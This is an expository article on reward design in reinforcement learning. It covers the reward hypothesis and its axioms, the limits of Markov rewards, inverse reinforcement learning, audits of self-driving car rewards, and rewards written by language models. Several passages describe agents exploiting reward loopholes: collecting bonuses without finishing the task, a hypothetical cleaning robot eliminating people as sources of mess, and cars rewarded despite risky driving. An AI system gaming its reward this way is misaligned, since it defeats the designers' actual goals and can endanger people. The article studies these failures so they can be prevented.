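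This is a good answer to Roitblat's charge of circularity, although parts of the article remain true by definition. For instance, Silver's group wrote that if an environment needs social intelligence, then reward maximisation will produce it. This must be true if "needs" means that no agent can reach the maximum reward without it. The claims that could be false are that beaches and forests need such abilities, and that a learning agent will get close enough to the maximum to acquire them. For example, an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might learn to grind stones into shape without ever speaking to anyone.

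The article also does not specify how rich the environment or how powerful the agent must be. If an experiment failed, a defender could always say that the environment was too poor or the agent too weak, much as an experimenter could protect the Weak Law by calling a response unlearnable. Meehl's remedy would work here too, by requiring the defender to name the environment, the learning method and the expected ability before the run.

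Silver and colleagues also described a kitchen robot that develops perception, memory and even social skills because it maximises cleanliness. Glukhov objected that such a robot might instead destroy every source of mess, including the pets, the children and their parents. This is a strong objection to "cleanliness" as a reward specification, but it barely weakens the thesis about intelligence, because the robot would also need perception and planning to do this.

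### A reward that fits anything

The reward hypothesis can also be empty, depending on what a reward is allowed to take into account. In its emptiest version, the reward is defined from behaviour. For any policy π that picks one action after each history, we can define a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what π would do and 0 otherwise. π is then optimal because it earns the maximum reward at every step. For example, a robot that tips its dirt back on the floor is optimal under a reward for doing so. No conceivable behaviour could therefore refute the claim that an agent maximises some reward.

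Sutton's hypothesis is about goals, and Bowling and colleagues represent a goal as a person's preferences among histories and among gambles over histories. A history is a sequence of observations and actions. They then ask whether there is always a reward that ranks policies in the same order as those preferences.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a preference obeys four axioms if and only if there is a *utility function* u that represents it. This function assigns a number to every history, and the preferred gamble is always the one with the higher expected number. Given such a function, Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a new step t after a history h as

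r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

where h·t is the history h followed by t. Suppose the householder would put the evening so far at 7, and at 4 once the robot has broken the vase. The reward for the step in which the vase breaks is then −3. Over a whole evening these differences cancel in the middle and add up to the utility of the complete history minus that of an empty one. The policy with the highest expected reward is therefore the one the householder prefers.

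The same cancellation made potential-based shaping harmless, because it left nothing the agent could influence. Here u acts as the potential, but its value at the end of the history remains, and that value is the entire goal. The construction works for every preference that satisfies the axioms, but the designer must already know how good each history is before she can compute any reward. Bowling and colleagues add that the calculation generally needs a complete memory of the past, which a limited agent or observer may not have.

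### What the four axioms exclude

Even this permissive version could be false, since a goal may violate the axioms. *Completeness* means that for any two gambles, a person either prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who can't compare justice with mercy at all violates it. *Transitivity* rules out preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

*Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Bowling and colleagues mention an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. Suppose its owner puts safety strictly first. A safe, punctual trip (A) is better than a safe, late one (B), which is better than a punctual trip with a crash (C). Any gamble between A and C with a chance of a crash, however small, is worse than B. With no chance of a crash, the gamble is just A, which is better than B. No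 gamble is exactly as good as B, so no single number per history can represent the owner's strict priority on safety.

*Independence* requires that if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and some third outcome C is better than a gamble between B and C at the same odds. A limit on an average can violate this. Suppose that the taxi should carry as many passengers as possible, on condition that it uses at most 10 units of energy on average:

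| Plan | Expected passengers | Expected energy | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | yes |
| B | 14 | 12 | no |
| C | 4 | 6 | yes |
| Coin toss between A and C | 7 | 8 | yes |
| Coin toss between B and C | 9 | 9 | yes |

On its own, A is better than B because B exceeds the limit. But a coin toss between B and C is better than a coin toss between A and C. Csaba Szepesvári used problems with this kind of constraint in 2020 to challenge the reward hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues reply that such problems do not always fit their notion of goals and purposes. But a taxi firm with an average energy budget plainly has a goal. If we refuse to call it one because it violates an axiom, the hypothesis becomes true by definition.

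In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) responded to Silver's group by arguing for several separate rewards instead of a single number. This lets a designer express more in some problems with several objectives. Someone still has to decide how the objectives trade off, and a single number can capture that decision only if the decision satisfies the four axioms.

### The fifth axiom

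In practice, designers almost always use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest experience. The robot gets a point for a clean floor now, whatever happened an hour ago. Bowling and colleagues proved that a preference needs one more property before such a reward can represent it. They call this *temporal γ-indifference*. Let t·A be the history A with one extra step t put in front. In terms of utility, the axiom is

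u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on t but not on A or B. An early step may therefore reduce how much the difference between two continuations matters, but it can't reverse which of them is better.

Bowling and colleagues state the axiom as indifference between gambles, without using utilities. Suppose someone has an equal chance of a splendid evening or a dull one, and a ten-minute wait must come before one of the two. When γ(t) is 1, the axiom requires her not to care which evening the wait precedes. If she would rather have it before the dull one, then γ(t) can't be 1 for her, although a smaller value may still fit.

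To get from the axiom to a reward, let B be the empty history, set its utility to zero, and write r(t) for the utility of the single step t. The formula becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

We can apply it again to the first step of A, then to each later step. The result is r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …, which is the discounted return with a discount that may vary from step to step. Conversely, any sum of this form satisfies the axiom. It follows that a Markov reward and discount represent a preference if and only if the preference satisfies all five axioms. This result is called the *Markov reward theorem*.

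Ordinary preferences easily violate the fifth axiom. A tourist may prefer an afternoon in a museum to one on the beach, unless she has already spent the morning in a museum. That morning reverses her ranking of the two afternoons, so γ(t) would have to be negative. A designer can test for this before writing any reward by asking the stakeholder to rank the same two continuations after several different beginnings. If the ranking changes, no Markov reward over the current description of the situation will match the stakeholder's preferences.

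An aversion to risk can have the same effect. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that receives a random reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Each policy's score is its average total reward minus four times the variance of that total. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, so the average is 1.5, the variance is 0.25 and the score is 0.5. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, so the score is 1. The best choice therefore depends on the first reward. Bowling and colleagues say that this violates the fifth axiom and that a designer can fix it by including the first reward in the state.

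That fix recovers the best policy in this example, but not the whole ranking. The same score ranks a certain total of 2 above a certain total of 1, but ranks a coin toss between 2 and 0 (−3) below a coin toss between 1 and 0 (−0.5). The score therefore also violates independence, which remembering the past can't fix.

### Two rooms and two cloths

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of a task that no Markov reward can express. In a version with a cleaning robot, the robot alternates between wiping the kitchen and the bathroom, starting with the kitchen, and its choices don't affect this order. In each room it uses cloth a or cloth b. The householder wants it to use a different cloth in each room, but doesn't mind which goes where. If ab stands for the policy "a in the kitchen, b in the bathroom", she wants ab or ba and rejects aa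 and bb.

A Markov reward assigns a number to each combination of room and cloth. Starting in the kitchen, the robot is there at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and in the bathroom at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. With a discount factor γ below 1, the value of using cloth i in the kitchen and cloth j in the bathroom is therefore

V(ij) = [R(kitchen, i) + γR(bathroom, j)] / (1 − γ²)

The kitchen and the bathroom contribute separately. The two wanted policies between them use each cloth once in each room, and so do the two unwanted ones, which means that

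V(ab) + V(ba) = V(aa) + V(bb)

If both wanted policies had higher values than both unwanted ones, the left side would be larger than the right, so no choice of the four numbers works. For example, a designer might give one point for a in the kitchen and one for b in the bathroom. This makes ab the best policy but ba the worst.

A reward that remembers the previous cloth solves the problem. It gives a point in the bathroom if the cloth differs from the one the robot has just used in the kitchen. Leaving out the discount, a round of both rooms earns the following:

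| Policy | Wanted? | Reward for room and cloth | Reward with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | no | 1 | 0 |
| ab | yes | 2 | 1 |
| ba | yes | 0 | 1 |
| bb | no | 1 | 0 |

We can turn the reward with memory back into a Markov reward by enlarging the state. The robot's state becomes "bathroom, having used a" or "bathroom, having used b" instead of just "bathroom", so the latest step again contains everything the reward needs. Whether a Markov reward can express a task therefore depends on what the designer includes in the state.

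In terms of the fifth axiom, the householder prefers b to a in the bathroom if the robot used a in the kitchen, and a to b if it used b. No value of γ(t) from 0 to 1 permits both preferences. The same problem arises even if the robot doesn't strictly alternate between the rooms. If ab and ba are both optimal in an environment where the agent reaches both states, then the two actions must be equally good in each state, so aa and bb are optimal too. Abel and colleagues mention a similar task on a grid, "always move in the same direction", in which the agent may pick any of the four directions but must stick to it.

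They also describe a different kind of failure, in which two policies differ only in what the agent would do in a room it never enters. No reward can rank one above the other, since both produce the same history. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assuming that people compare policies by the histories those policies produce. That seems reasonable for a cleaning robot, but someone might care what a robot would do in a fire, even if there never is one. The rewards from fire-free runs can't express that preference, and she would have to stage a fire to check whether the robot satisfies it.

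### Deciding whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues turned these observations into a procedure. The designer supplies a finite environment, including how actions change the state, and a list of acceptable policies. The procedure returns a Markov reward under which those policies are the best, or reports that none exists.

It first computes how often the agent will take each action in each state under each acceptable policy, giving later visits less weight. In the example with the cloths and γ = 0.9, policy ab uses a in the kitchen about 5.26 times and b in the bathroom about 4.74 times, after discounting. The value of a policy is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. The value is therefore linear in the unknown rewards, which makes the problem much easier.

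Next, the procedure lists the *fringe*, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. It then sets up a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The program requires all acceptable policies to have the same value and every fringe policy to have a value at least ε lower. The solution gives the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If that ε is above zero, the rewards do what the designer wants, and otherwise no Markov reward can.

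Comparing the acceptable policies with the fringe is enough because we can improve any policy that isn't optimal by changing its action in one state at a time. If we start with an unacceptable policy and improve it this way until it is optimal, we must pass through a fringe policy before reaching an acceptable one. The starting policy therefore has no more value than some fringe policy, and every fringe policy has less value than the acceptable ones. This greatly reduces the number of policies to compare. With ten states and three actions, there are 59,049 deterministic policies, but only 20 differ from any given policy in exactly one state.

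For the two cloths, the fringe consists of aa and bb. The program requires V(ab) = V(ba), V(aa) + ε ≤ V(ab) and V(bb) + ε ≤ V(ab). Adding the two inequalities and using V(ab) = V(ba) gives V(aa) + V(bb) + 2ε ≤ V(ab) + V(ba). Since V(aa) + V(bb) equals V(ab) + V(ba), ε can't be positive, and the procedure correctly finds no solution.

Abel and colleagues also checked whether such tasks are rare. They generated small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each measurement. In nearly every condition, some sets had no Markov reward. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. These results show that the two-room example isn't an isolated case, but they don't measure how often a real designer would run into the problem, because people don't choose tasks at random.

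The procedure assumes that the designer knows the environment exactly and can list the policies she would accept. For a large task, listing them may be harder than writing a reward. Even if a suitable reward exists for each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. If the reward can take only finitely many values, such as 0 and 1, the design problem becomes NP-hard, which means no known method solves large cases in a reasonable time.

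Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, considered using several rewards, each with a minimum that an acceptable policy must reach. For the two cloths, two rewards based on the discounted uses of cloth b are enough. With γ = 0.9, the discounted uses are 0 for aa, 4.7 for ab, 5.3 for ba and 10 for bb. One reward gives +1 per use with a minimum of 2, and the other gives −1 per use with a minimum of −8. Only ab and ba meet both conditions. Miura proved that for any sets of acceptable and unacceptable deterministic policies, some set of rewards and minimums can separate the two, provided no acceptable policy has the same visit counts as an unacceptable one.

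Miura also gave a geometrical test for when one reward with one minimum is enough. Each policy's visit counts define a point, and a single reward works exactly when no weighted average of the acceptable points equals a weighted average of the unacceptable ones. For the cloths, the midpoint between ab and ba is also the midpoint between aa and bb, so no single reward works. The pair of rewards that works gives the designer what she wants, but it doesn't support Sutton's hypothesis, because the agent has to satisfy two conditions rather than maximise one total.

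### From behaviour back to reward

If every goal were a reward, we might hope to learn an agent's goal by finding a reward that explains its behaviour, which is the aim of *inverse reinforcement learning*. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere is always a solution, because it makes every policy optimal, including the one we observed. By the shaping theorem, adding any potential-based term to one solution gives another.

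Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin and, among those, small and simple ones. The gap ε in Abel and colleagues' procedure serves a similar purpose, because without it a reward of zero would satisfy every requirement that one policy be at least as good as another. Such rules select one reward but don't show that the agent actually has it.

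All of this assumes that the agent behaves optimally, which people don't. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe an agent as a reward paired with a *planner*, which turns rewards into behaviour, possibly with mistakes. Suppose a robot always leaves the dirt where it is. It may like dirt and plan perfectly, dislike dirt and plan so badly that it always does the worst thing available, or care about nothing and follow a fixed habit. All three pairs produce the same behaviour, so no amount of observation can distinguish them.

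Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well, as scientists often do, doesn't help here. Turning a perfect planner with a given reward into a perfectly bad planner with the opposite reward takes only two minus signs, which add almost nothing to the length of the description. A realistic account of a person, with sensible goals and particular human weaknesses, is likely to be more complicated than any of these degenerate pairs of planner and reward, so preferring simplicity would tend to lead us away from it.

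They concluded that we need assumptions about the agent that don't come from its behaviour. We routinely make such assumptions about other people, for instance that a chess player who overlooks a checkmate wanted to win. If we ask the player, his answer is more behaviour to interpret, and it helps only if we assume that he is mostly sincere and knows what he was trying to do. Premack could measure a monkey's preferences from its free choices because he also made an assumption, that the monkey does more of what it prefers. His method predicts which activity will reinforce another, and it can do so even if the assumption isn't true of the monkey's inner goals.

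### Redescribing the outcomes

Enlarging the state removed the violation in the task with the two cloths, and one could try the same with almost any violation of the axioms. The philosopher John Broome discussed this problem for preferences in general in *Weighing Goods* (1991). In his example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But between staying at home and mountaineering, he chooses mountaineering because he thinks staying would be cowardly.

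Maurice's preferences seem to be circular, which would violate transitivity. He can reply that staying at home after turning down Rome is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down the mountains. There are then four outcomes instead of three, and the circle disappears. But if we may always distinguish outcomes by the options the person turned down, no pattern of choices violates transitivity. We can remove every violation of independence in the same way, by making the gamble that led to an outcome part of the outcome. The axioms would then exclude nothing, and a theorem that derives a reward from them would again apply to any behavior.

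Broome proposed restricting the descriptions so that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If staying at home really is cowardly when the alternative is the mountains, Maurice has a reason to distinguish it from staying at home when the alternative is something else, and his preferences are not circular. If the only difference is which option he turned down, the two cases are the same outcome and his preferences are circular.

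The cloth example passes this test because a cloth can carry germs from one room to the other, which is a good reason to treat "b after a" and "b after b" as different. The reward for doing whatever π would do fails the test, because no one has a reason to want an action just because a robot's policy picks it.

Broome recognised a drawback of his rule, which is that someone has to judge which preferences are rational, and we can't tell that from the preferences alone. People who follow David Hume in holding that no preference is irrational can't use the rule, and Broome argued that without it their axioms are empty. Others will accept the rule but disagree about cases, such as whether Maurice's staying at home is at all cowardly.

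Before training, a reward designer can at least write down which differences between two runs may affect their ranking, and why. Suppose she lists the cleanliness of the floor, broken objects and the reuse of a cloth. If the householder prefers one of two runs that are alike in all three respects, either the list is incomplete or the householder has made a mistake. The designer can add an item, such as noise late at night, but she then has to rank other runs by it too, and the householder may disagree with those rankings.

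## Hand-written rewards for self-driving cars

A self-driving car should bring its passengers to their destination quickly, legally and comfortably without hitting anyone, and a designer who trains it by reinforcement learning has to combine these goals into one number. Researchers have published many such reward functions, so outsiders can check them. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021; journal version 2023), Knox, Allievi and colleagues audited the rewards in 19 publications. They included every paper on the subject that they had found at a leading robotics or machine learning venue, plus some from venues devoted to driving. For ten of the papers, they tried to reconstruct the full reward specification, mostly by writing to the authors.

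"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" applies eight "sanity checks" to reward functions for self-driving cars. Four of them look for unsafe reward shaping, preferences that don't match people's, undesired risk tolerance, and loopholes the car could learn to exploit. A reward function that fails any of these four has a fault, while failing any of the other four is only a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
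|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 use shaping, and arguably 2 more |
| Preference order | A clearly worse drive gets a higher return | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | Driving beats parking at a crash rate people would not accept | 9 of 9 |
| Loophole | A trained car behaves badly because it pays | One mild case, no catastrophic ones |
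| Missing attribute | Something people care about has no term | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until the agent behaved | 8 of the 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the specification | 9 of 10 |

### Paying for a style of driving

To find unsafe shaping, the checker determines whether each reward term measures an outcome, such as a collision, or a behaviour meant to lead to a good outcome. If a term rewards a behaviour, the checker looks for a reason to think it harmless, such as the use of potential-based shaping. Reward functions in the audited papers favoured staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, steering straight and not changing lanes. Each of these is bad driving in some situations. For instance, a penalty for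 changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Eight of the ten closely examined papers used shaping. None of them separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it changed the best policy. One, about a racing game, did report a bad effect. The car missed the fastest line, partly because it always tried to stay in the middle of the track.

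A penalty for fuel could also discourage a car from accelerating out of danger, but Knox and colleagues consider it acceptable because people really do pay for fuel. If the penalty has the right weight, the car will give up safety for fuel only where that is a good trade. Being in the centre of the lane has no such value of its own. But whether a term is shaping can depend on where the car is. One paper rewarded the car for keeping to the right-hand lane when that lane was free. Some US states require this by law, so the term measures compliance there and is shaping elsewhere.

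### A crash and a parked car

The preference check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car, so the reward function should give it a higher return.

For example, the reward function in the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracted 2 points for leaving the lane completely and 0.00002 times the damage from a collision, which Knox and colleagues took to range from 0 to 1. On a one-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h, then leaves its lane and crashes halfway, earns 500 + 3 − 2, or about 501 points, while a parked car earns none. The table gives Knox and colleagues' estimates for this paper and four others.

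| Task in the audited paper | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving (CARLA) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Motorway driving | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Turning at a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(For the crowd, the audit's appendix prints −515.71 as the return for a crash, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, which also matches the rest of the calculation.)

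The reward in the motorway paper subtracts 10 points for a crash and adds 1 point for each frame at top speed. At the assumed 30 frames per second, driving at top speed makes up for a crash in a third of a second. The reward in the motion planner paper subtracts 50 points for a crash and 50 for running out of time. It also subtracts points for every second the car is below its target speed, so parking is by far the worst option. Only the junction and crowd rewards give a parked car a higher score than a crashed one.

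These figures depend on assumptions about speed and distance, and one of the seven rewards that failed was for the racing game, where a crash hurts nobody. The returns are also undiscounted, although nearly all the papers discounted future rewards in training. Discounting would mostly make the failures worse, because the reward for driving comes before the penalty for crashing. With ten steps per second and γ = 0.99, the penalty for a crash 30 seconds away shrinks to 5% of its full value.

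### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward can rank these drives correctly and still favour reckless driving. In an example used by Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, a car gets +10 for arriving, −50 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. If it arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes, driving and parking are equally good when

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

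which gives p = 5/6. The reward therefore favours driving whenever the risk of a crash is below one in six. A car that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 4, so this reward would send it out.

The value of p at which driving and parking are equal is called the *indifference point*. It exists because of the continuity axiom. Writing G for the return of a drive, we have

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(arrive) − G(crash)]

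Knox and colleagues turned this into a distance per crash. At the indifference point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for each crash, and the trip with the crash covers half the route, so the distance is

(p/(1 − p) + ½) × length of the route

For the junction, p is 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835, and the route is about 20 metres long, so driving earns a higher reward than parking if the car goes more than about 110 metres between crashes. For the crowd, p is 0.962 and the route is 40 metres long, so the threshold is about one kilometre.

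They compared these distances with crashes reported to the police in the United States. As a very low standard, they estimated the crash rate of legally drunk 16- and 17-year-olds by multiplying the rate for drivers of that age by 37, which gave about one crash every 2,000 kilometres. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. Under the strictest, the crowd reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers and still be acceptable.

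The comparison with the crowd reward is a little unfair, because the car in that paper moved at 1.35 metres per second, about walking pace, and the penalty grows with the square of the car's speed. But even at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), with the other figures unchanged, a crash every 45 kilometres is still acceptable under the reward.

The formula also shows that the same rewards set different safety standards on different routes. Rewards of +10, −50 and 0 allow one crash every 5.5 route lengths, which is every 5.5 kilometres for one-kilometre trips and every 550 kilometres for hundred-kilometre trips. On ten-kilometre trips, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 50 to about 2,000 to require the car to be even as safe as the drunk teenagers, and to about 74,000 to require it to be as safe as sober ones. A crash penalty of −50 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing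 the length of the trip and the reward for finishing it.

A low crash penalty can help early in training, because a car that is still learning crashes constantly and may learn never to move if the penalty is heavy. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they object to writing the low penalty into the definition of the task. The designer can instead start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin training with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the car improves.

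### Loopholes, gaps and overlaps

To check a suspected loophole, the designer takes a run in which the trained car did something undesirable and describes a version without that behaviour, changing as little else as possible. If the original run has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. The audit's only example is the racing car that kept to the middle of the track. Knox and colleagues suspect that the designers had already found and removed the catastrophic loopholes through trial and error.

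A *missing attribute* is an outcome that people care about but the reward leaves out. If no term covers passenger comfort, a car loses no reward by braking violently. None of the ten reward functions printed in the audit has a term for fuel. Adding a term can be harder than noticing that it is missing, as Knox and colleagues found when they tried to define progress. The fraction of the route completed, an obvious choice, gives the same average score to a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would prefer the taxi that cancels, so this seemingly straightforward measure fails a check against their preferences.

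*Redundant attributes* count the same outcome twice. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair bills, both penalise a dented bumper. The designer can split the collision term into harm to people, harm to other objects and damage to the car, then drop the last part. Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing every term in money, so that the designer doesn't need arbitrary weights. Even the risk of death has an official price, since the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. People may dispute that figure, but they can compare it with what drivers and governments pay to reduce risk, which they can't do with a penalty of −50 points.

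An *incomplete description* makes all the other checks harder. Only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward function, discount factor, conditions for ending a run and length of a time step. The motorway paper's lead author didn't know how much simulated time a frame represented. If the reward is given at every step, halving the step length doubles the reward a car receives per second but leaves the crash penalty unchanged.

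### Tuning the reward until the agent behaves

Designing a reward by trial and error risks fitting it to one particular learner, though fixing the cause of bad behaviour seems sensible. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this risk in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can't eat while thirsty. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

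A reward here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A designer can state the task exactly by giving 1 point for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. She may also reward the agent for not being thirsty, hoping it will more quickly learn to drink.

Booth and colleagues tested 107 rewards with four standard learning algorithms. One reward gave −0.1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.2 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. With the DDQN algorithm, the agent spent an average of 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or about 46 per episode. With another algorithm, A2C, it spent 107 steps without hunger across all 5,000 episodes. They had picked this reward because the difference was so large, so some of it was probably luck. When they ran the test 30 more times, the averages were still far apart,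 at about 139,000 steps with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C.

They also ranked 5,196 rewards by how well a single algorithm, Q-learning, performed with each. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.07 with the old one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the 107 rewards, the correlation between rankings from different algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Each result was an average of only ten training runs, so noise must have lowered these correlations somewhat, but a designer who changes the learner still has to test the reward again.

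Thirty people with experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning each spent an hour choosing a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the best results. Of their final rewards, 25 matched the task when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. So more than half of the experts described a different task from the one they were given, even on a grid with at most 36 squares.

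Booth and colleagues looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked in the easy layouts. Fifteen had rejected a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and chose one that scored 1,031. With three algorithms and several rewards per person, a few such cases could arise by chance, but a gap that large is very unlikely to.

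The experts' comments suggest why so many rewards were invalid. Most experts (83%) rated how good each condition was and used the ratings as rewards, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One expert gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for being only thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry and 1 for being neither. These values seem to rank single moments reasonably, but the best policy under them is to stay at the water and drink for ever. An agent there can collect 0.3 on most steps by drinking. A walk to the food may take nine steps, and the agent has only a 39% chance of getting there without becoming thirsty. If it does become thirsty, it loses a point on every step back to the water.

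### More drives and finer scores

The eight checks can refute a reward but can't prove it correct. A reward could rank arriving, parking and crashing in the right order, with a sensible tolerance for risk, and still encourage a car to drive dangerously close to cyclists. The checks would miss this because none of the three drives includes a cyclist. They also depend on people's judgements. Everyone agrees on how to rank a parked car and a certain crash, but a passenger who is late for work and a parent who lives on the route may disagree about a car that drives fast past a school. In that case the check only shows whose preferences the reward matches.

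Muslimani and colleagues extended the preference check to many runs by defining a score called the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. It compares a person's ranking of a set of runs, or of gambles over runs, with the ranking given by the reward. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs ordered the same way in both rankings minus the number ordered differently, all divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 to 1, and potential-based shaping doesn't affect it if the runs being compared begin in the same way.

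Suppose we use the rewards of +10, −50 and 0 to rank arriving, staying parked, a certain crash, and a gamble with a 10% chance of a crash. A person would probably agree with the reward on five of the six pairs but prefer parking to the gamble. The score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, which is fairly high for a reward that would send out a car with a 10% chance of crashing. The score counts serious and minor disagreements equally, so a designer should look at the individual pairs as well as the total.

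Muslimani and colleagues also warn that similar runs can hide faults elsewhere, and recommend including very different kinds of behaviour. In Hungry Thirsty, scores based on 12 runs were highly correlated with scores based on 1,200, but driving can go wrong in many more ways than a small grid task. In a study, 11 practitioners picked the better of two rewards 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. But the "expert" ranking behind the score came from the true measure of the task, which designers of driving rewards don't have.

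*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead used a score based on a human expert's choices. Eleven practitioners each set eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft that had to land on a pad. Six of them saw the score, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad in 63% of runs, compared with 20% for the five who didn't see it. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because the groups were so small. Participants who saw the score still adjusted their weights an average of 44 times.

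Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a procedure meant to prevent the faults found in the audit. The designer lists her aims and asks why each one matters, so that "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become "minimise time". She then chooses a measure for each aim and drops any that others already cover. To set the weights, she asks a person to choose between pairs of invented drives, and each answer rules out some of the remaining possible weights. The invented drives can include events too rare to appear in any recording. But because each question concerns only what the earlier answers left open, no answer can contradict another, so one careless choice could rule out the right weights without anyone noticing.

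Their example also shows how easy it is to reintroduce a proxy. They suggest measuring collisions by peak acceleration or jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes. This measure would give a car that brakes hard to avoid a cyclist a worse score than one that rolls into a pedestrian at walking pace. The preference check would expose the problem if someone thought to compare those two drives.

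### Rewards written by language models

Researchers also have language models write reward functions as computer code. *DriveMind* (2025) describes Revolve, in which a model writes driving rewards in Python, a program evaluates them on a small set of human-annotated drives, and the best ones become the basis for new versions. *DriveMind* warns that the code may be invalid or fit those few drives too closely. *LearningFlow* (2025) uses one model to analyse an urban driving task and then another to write the reward, and it revises that reward using feedback from training.

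*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates trial and error by organising the search for a reward as a tree. Each branch changes an earlier reward, for example by adding a term, adjusting a weight or combining two successful rewards. The program trains a policy on each new reward and uses the result to decide which branch to extend. Gao and colleagues define the goal as finding the reward with which a given learning algorithm achieves the highest score. Fitting the reward to that algorithm therefore counts as success, although Booth's results give reason to doubt that the same reward would work with another one.

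The preference and risk checks apply to both hand-written and generated rewards. A designer could run the generated code on a scripted crash, a parked car and a successful trip, and compare the three returns before any training. This would take very little time compared with training a policy for each candidate reward.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined faults in reward code written by language models, using grid puzzles and simulated robots. Some rewards let the agent keep collecting bonuses without finishing the task. Others were based on wrong interpretations of the program's variables. In a puzzle where the agent must cross a strip of lava, it succeeded 64% of the time when rewarded only for reaching the goal, but 38% of the time with a reward that the model wrote in one attempt.

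Their remedy is an automatic version of the loophole check. After a short training run, a program issues a warning if the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent completes the task less than 20% of the time. The language model receives the warning and rewrites the reward, up to three times. In a puzzle where the agent must find a key and open a door, the success rate rose from 2% without any added reward to 98%. In a harder puzzle, it rose from 31% with the model's first version of the reward to 87%.

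The flag works only if the program can measure success separately from the reward. It raised false alarms for simulated robots that learn to run, because running has no clear point at which the task is complete. The repairs may also matter less than these gains suggest. Much of the advantage disappeared when Wang and colleagues gave the model the same general warnings about common faults before its first attempt. They compared three language models on two puzzles, and none of the six differences between one attempt and repeated repair was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Having the model write several rewards and keeping the best was also competitive with repeated repair when both used the same number of calls and training episodes.

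## Learned rewards in a changed environment

For many tasks nobody can write a reward formula, so designers train a reward model on expert demonstrations or on people's choices between pairs of runs. Unlike a formula, such a model has no named terms for a tester to check, and its training examples often come from a single environment. It may fit every example and still fail when a wall, a goal or a robot's leg changes.

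### From examples to a reward

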